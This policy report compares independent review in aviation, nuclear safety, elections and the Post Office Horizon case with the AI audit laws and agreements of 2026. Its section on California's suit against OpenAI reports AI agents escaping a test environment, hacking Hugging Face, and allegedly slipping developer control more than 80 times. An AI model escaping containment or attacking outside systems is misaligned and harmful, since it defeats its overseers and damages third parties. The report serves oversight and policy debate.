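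A study commissioned by Greenpeace and excerpted by the campaign group WISE also criticises the lack of a pass mark. The Federal Reserve's tests of banks produce a number that sets how much capital each bank must hold, whereas a reactor could do badly in the nuclear tests without any automatic consequence. The regulators had some reason to avoid a pass mark, since plants differ in design and location, and a single mark might have encouraged operators to aim for the minimum. But without one, a reader could learn of a plant's weakness and not know whether its regulator would tolerate it.

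Publicity and repeated checks partly made up for this. A plan that ENSREG drafted in July 2012 required each country to publish, by the end of the year, a list of the improvements it would make, according to the French regulator ASN (2012). Experts from other countries reviewed the lists in 2013. In 2014 the European Union changed its law to require a joint review of a chosen safety topic at least every six years. Regulators chose ageing for the first review, which began in 2017. The gap in the original tests had therefore lasted about six years, but people could see it because the tests' scope was public.

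### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. US law lets the FAA delegate this work to a manufacturer's staff, who then act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. One practical reason for this is that those engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head also told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Most aircraft approved in this way have been very safe.

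But delegation works only if the regulator learns what it needs to know. MCAS could originally move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. Boeing later let it act at low speed and move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements approved the training without knowing about the change, and the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

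Boeing's method also had gaps. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down, stop when the pilots corrected it, and then push again. The FAA later listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated pushes as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit.

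On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the tail surface moved on its own. In December the agency estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

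China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash. The European Union followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The first effective check on the FAA's judgement therefore came from foreign regulators, who controlled their own airspace and didn't need approval from the FAA or Boeing. They had little evidence when they acted, but later investigations linked MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, to both crashes.

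### What the international review found

The FAA commissioned a review from an international panel, which submitted its report in October 2019. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) lists regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe among the panel's members, along with FAA and NASA staff. The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. It also found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it gave the FAA (quoted by Reuters).

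The panel was just as critical of the FAA. It found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Those employees had the access that outside evaluators of AI models usually want, but Boeing could still penalize them for using it.

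The panel reached these conclusions even though the FAA had set it up and had staff on it. But it was set up to recommend changes and had no say over when the aircraft would fly again. The FAA decided that in November 2020, after publishing the proposed repair and inviting comments. The new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show too steep an angle. European regulators did their own examination and test flights before allowing the aircraft back in January 2021. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

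An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Outside evaluators often test an early version of a model, and the developer may then give it new tools, train it further or loosen its filters. An evaluation should therefore lapse if the developer makes a change that could affect the result. Someone other than the developer should help decide which changes count, because Boeing's staff were the ones who knew how much MCAS had changed.

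### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of these branches and had to make up certain losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office relied on Horizon, investigated the shortfalls and brought most of the prosecutions itself, so nobody independent checked its evidence before it reached court.

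Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical for complex systems. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a machine. But a subpostmaster who doubted Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, needed evidence of its faults, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

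Fujitsu's engineers kept a "known error log", which described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, for theft. A defence expert asked for error records but did not get what he needed. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The bug is the first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). A jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

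As with New York's DNA program, defendants could not test the software used against them. They also could not reconstruct what had happened in their branches, because they could see only part of the data.

### Reviewers the Post Office could ignore

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired an outside firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate subpostmasters' complaints. The firm's first report, in July 2013, disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. That month a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015. People whose convictions rested on that witness's evidence did not learn of the barrister's advice until 2020.

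Both warnings were largely right, and the Post Office had them six years before a court ruled on Horizon. Neither Second Sight nor the barrister could make the Post Office reopen a case, and it controlled who saw their work.

The subpostmasters eventually got a more powerful reviewer when Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office in the High Court. The Post Office first questioned whether the error log was relevant and then argued that it belonged to Fujitsu, but the claimants' expert later received thousands of error records. Both sides' experts examined them and agreed on a good deal. After losing an earlier judgment, the Post Office also tried unsuccessfully to have the judge, Peter Fraser, removed for apparent bias.

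In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Fraser found that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), give much weight to careful evidence from experts and witnesses in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*. They have an interest in that view because they won the case, but the court could hardly have reached its conclusions without the error records.

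Winning the civil case did not overturn anyone's conviction, because a civil court had no power over criminal verdicts. The two sides had already settled on 11 December 2019, and legal costs consumed most of the £57.75 million the Post Office paid (Post Office, 2019). When Fraser handed down his ruling on 16 December, he also dealt with referring the matter to the director of public prosecutions, because he was concerned about evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases (High Court, 2019).

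The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. By early 2024, courts had quashed about 100. Parliament quashed hundreds more at once that May, a few months after a television drama about the subpostmasters caused a public outcry.

A public inquiry, which could compel witnesses to testify, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also concluded that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce false data.

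AI developers hold similar records, such as results of failed tests and reports of jailbreaks, and a government laboratory holds the logs of its own tests. Anyone who relies on a technical system to justify a decision should have to disclose the system's known faults at the start. Otherwise, people challenging the decision have to guess which records exist before they can request them.

### The four cases compared

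| Requirement | Voting machines | Nuclear plants | 737 MAX before the crashes | Horizon before the *Bates* case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | Draft criteria and rules for the attacks | A common specification | General rules, but no public analysis of MCAS | None; courts presumed the system worked |
| Access for outsiders | Machines and source code | Reports and selected sites | The FAA had incomplete information | Defendants did not get the error log |
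| Reproducible findings | Two teams found weaknesses by different methods | Reviewers checked reasoning but relied on operators' data | Nobody outside Boeing checked the complete system | Defendants could not repeat Fujitsu's analysis |
| Independence | Researchers chosen by a university | Operators went first, then regulators and foreign reviewers | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's work | The Post Office investigated and prosecuted |
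| Power to overturn | Secretary of state and courts | National regulators | The FAA, and foreign regulators in their own airspace | Courts, which lacked the evidence |
| What followed | New limits within a week of the first reports | Improvements over several years | 346 deaths and a 20-month US grounding | About 1,000 convictions, many quashed decades later |

The review that lacked pass marks and the one that lacked time still found real weaknesses. In the other two cases, the organisation under scrutiny controlled what its examiners learned. This pattern is consistent with the argument for giving outsiders access by right, but four famous cases can't prove it, and there is no comparison group like the one for the Gujarat auditors. The two failures are also well known because they were disasters, while delegated work that goes well rarely gets a report, so these cases help show how review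 can fail but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models change much faster. Bowen's researchers took about seven weeks to test machines that counties expected to use for years. California did not withdraw its last approvals for Diebold's former systems until August 2019, according to the California Secretary of State's *Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold)*. The nuclear review took over a year from the first request to the final report. A frontier model may have a successor within three months, so a review that took as long as the nuclear one would mostly describe models that people had stopped using. It could still be useful if it examined how a developer tests and records changes, since those practices usually last longer than any one model.

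Tests of AI are also less mature. Aircraft engineers can learn from decades of crash investigations, and they routinely ask what happens when a single sensor fails. AI testers have no comparable record of known failures, and they still disagree about basic matters such as how to score a model that cheats. An AI review could have full access, independent staff and a published method, and still reach the wrong answer because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

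The third difference is that few physical laws limit what a model might do. Engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor's fuel heats up without cooling, and so how long operators have to act. They can also raise an imagined flood ten centimetres at a time until something fails. Prompts don't fall along a scale like that. A model may refuse a thousand versions of a request and answer the next, and testers have no equation for calculating how close it came to answering the last one it refused. Physical laws didn't limit Horizon's behaviour either, but people had written its code, so an engineer could trace a false shortfall to the lines that caused it. Nobody can yet reliably trace a language model's errors to particular numbers among the billions it has learned.

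These differences weaken comparisons about testing much more than comparisons about disclosure. The FAA could have learned that MCAS had become more powerful, and Misra's lawyers could have read an error log, without any technical advance. In both cases someone already had the information and did not pass it on. A developer can likewise tell its evaluators about a changed model or a failed test today, even if the tests are crude.

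## What do current laws and agreements require?

In the United States, developers still decide for themselves most of what they tell outside evaluators. The federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary, and the laws passed by California, New York and Illinois take effect in stages up to 2029. The European Union has gone further by empowering the European Commission, since August 2026, to test a general-purpose model, order its withdrawal and fine its provider. The American rules mostly bind developers rather than the government, so they offer little help to a company that thinks the government has wrongly restricted its model.

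### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which the NSA director, after consulting other officials, designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

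A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are all voluntary. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

Section 3(c) of the order prevents officials from treating that section as authority for compulsory licensing. But it does not stop them from using other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Fable 5 order was based on export-control law, so it did not contradict the text.

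Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that disagreed with a designation could complain to the NSA but could not rely on the order in court. Outsiders could not check the designation, because they do not know the threshold.

The White House kept the resulting framework secret. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its announced duties do not include hearing appeals.

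### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
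4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's wording. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This is easier to pass than a test of whether the controls are good enough, because a company that intended weak controls could pass it. The auditor reports to a board committee, and none of the four promises requires the company to publish the findings.

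The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore receive equally favourable reports after very different audits. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, are not signatories.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with bipartisan support. Its requirements grow with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

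A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organisations that assess AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give officials an express power they lacked in June. But the Commerce Department would both license the evaluators and decide whether to stop a developer, so an evaluator that disagreed with the secretary would be contradicting the department that licensed it.

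The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought he could combine several AI bills for a House vote in December. The FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier safety laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, with federal rules.

Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to vote on AI bills in the summer, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, postponed the session because senators could not agree on a package (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*).

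### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides on release and uses outside evaluators. The law therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company can drop a promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

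The company must also publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The summary need not be detailed enough for anyone to repeat the tests.

Companies can remove trade secrets and security information from these documents, but must describe what they removed, justify it and keep the full version for five years. A later investigator would therefore have the documents to examine, but the rule doesn't require companies to keep a working copy of the model.

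Companies must publish the report only when they release a model, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it reportedly shelved after internal tests. Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see the summaries.

SB 53 also excludes harm from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by arguing that a rival's model gives the same help. This baseline is stricter than the moving one in the industry's severity scales for jailbreaks.

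### Which incidents California learns about

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. If an AI agent breaks into another company without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, the developer must report it only if the agent got around the developer's controls by deceiving the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation.

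These penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group could publicise its complaint, but it could not ask a court to impose the fine. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

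SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, even if the company invited them to investigate.

### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for that status. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that does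 poor work or misrepresents itself.

A designated organisation can accept payment from a developer at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of bribery but not the pressure to please clients that distorted audits in Gujarat. The developer can still choose its auditor, and the law expressly does not require developers to have an audit.

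Developers may still want an audit because SB 813 makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer might gain some protection in court by choosing a lenient auditor, so it matters a great deal how strictly the agency writes and enforces its criteria.

California's SB 813 was stronger in July, when it would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law omits the commission, but Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still called the bill a landmark and said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

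The companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or conduct covered audits. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must refuse work where a financial or personal interest would likely impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

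AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, unless another conflict rule prevents it. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the summary of AB 1405 includes no duty to publish it.

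### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

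Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Evaluators are scarce, so some developers may have to settle for a shallow audit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it had them under control. The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

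The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing Bonta's investigation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. If that is accurate, the investigators OpenAI invited from METR and Redwood saw far more evidence about the Hugging Face attack than Bonta, a state official with legal power to demand it.

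No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them.

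Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is industry-wide, though a common practice can still be careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

A lawsuit has advantages as a form of review. A judge can enforce demands for documents, and Bonta wants one to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. But this review comes late, since Bonta filed four months after the attack and a trial could be years away. The judge will also have to decide which safeguards were adequate, though no California law sets a technical standard for testing dangerous models.

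### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

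Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The provider has no role in choosing the experts, so the Commission can get a finding from someone who doesn't need the provider's future business.

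Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

The Act also limits how the Commission can act against providers. Under rules taken from EU product law, the Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

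The provider can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel a measure. They can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When a technical assessment is complex, judges usually check it for obvious errors rather than redo it. Filing a case does not suspend a restriction, so a provider that wants it lifted before the court rules has to ask for a temporary order.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

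Providers can show they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but providers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

Signatories to the code must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra.

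A signatory can skip the external evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the Commission's AI Office why it qualified for the exception.

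The exception for providers that search for an evaluator and can't find one is sensible in a field with so few evaluators. But it weakens the rule most when evaluators are busiest, because the code doesn't require a provider to postpone its release until an evaluator is available. A provider could also make the search fail by offering evaluators poor terms, though the AI Office could challenge its explanation.

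After release, signatories must give some outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and publish what they find. This promise is close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

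### The instruments compared

For Illinois, the table covers only the audit.

| Instrument and status | Published methods | Evaluator access | Independence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force; voluntary for developers) | None; the benchmark is classified | Government gets up to 30 days if the developer agrees | Government testers | No enforceable rights |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None; companies will discuss standards | Each company sets its own terms | "Independent" auditor that the company can choose | A committee of the company's board |
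| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Model cards and risk plans | Independent audits | Commerce Department licenses auditors | Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework and summaries of tests | None required | Company discloses how far it used outsiders | Attorney general can sue |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (rules due by 2028 and 2029) | Designated auditors summarise their methods each year | None; audits are optional | Rules on conflicts, but developers can choose and pay | State can remove auditors |
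| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Not compared | Annual audit | Independent auditor | Not compared |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | None required | None required | Attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Technical documents for regulators | Commission can demand access, including source code | Commission can appoint experts | Right to be heard, then EU courts |
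| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries, where needed | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Provider chooses and must explain its choice | Commission checks compliance |

### What no instrument requires

None of the rules described above requires an outside body to publish a threshold before a test and state what will happen if a model crosses it. SB 53 leaves both to the developer. The executive order's threshold is secret. The EU must have a "serious and substantiated concern" before ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but the Commission decides how much evidence is enough.

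Current laws and agreements also don't require anyone to reproduce a disputed finding. The Commission could use its powers to reproduce one, but it doesn't have to do so before it restricts a model. Developers don't have to preserve the version of a model that a researcher tested.

No current law or agreement sets a deadline for an independent ruling on an emergency restriction. The EU comes closest because it provides for a prompt review after an urgent measure, but the Commission does that review itself. In the United States, a developer in Anthropic's position would still depend on the general law that applied in June. Officials also do not have to state the conditions under which they would restore a model.

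These rules also don't give customers, or people whom a model might harm, the right to demand a review. A hospital that loses access to a model, or fears an attack by one, can complain to a regulator or attorney general, who may or may not act.

### Voluntary rules or statutes?

The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President JD Vance stressed when the White House unveiled the Accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Speed is the best argument for this approach. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators about seven weeks after the Accord, while California's agency has almost 16 months to write its criteria for auditors.

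Voluntary access can also be deeper than the access laws require. No American law in the table requires anything like METR's access to Anthropic. Testing methods are still unsettled, so a law requiring today's tests might leave developers preparing for the wrong ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, though he had just signed it and has an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

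The main problem with voluntary arrangements is that a developer can change or leave them when they become burdensome, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. The arrangements also don't bind developers that never signed, and the developers most likely to refuse to sign may be the ones whose safeguards most need checking.

A statute can also protect developers. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal over GPT-5.6. A law that let officials restrict models could also require those officials to give written reasons, meet deadlines and defend their evidence before an outside body. Companies that oppose regulation because they fear arbitrary government decisions have a good reason to want that kind of law.

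Passing a statute does not guarantee that AI decisions will be transparent, technically grounded or independently reviewable. SB 53 lets developers write most of their own standards, and SB 813 lost its commission before it passed. A federal law could weaken review if it replaced state rules with softer ones. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, but preserved general consumer-protection laws. Bonta's unfair-competition claim might survive under such a law, though OpenAI could argue that a suit about how it tests models is an attempt to regulate how it builds them.

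The argument about speed applies mainly to test methods, which evaluators may need to revise several times a year. It is much weaker against duties that would change little between models, such as keeping a copy of a disputed model, telling evaluators about failed tests and giving a developer the reasons for a restriction. A legislature could require those duties and leave test methods to a published standard that specialists update.
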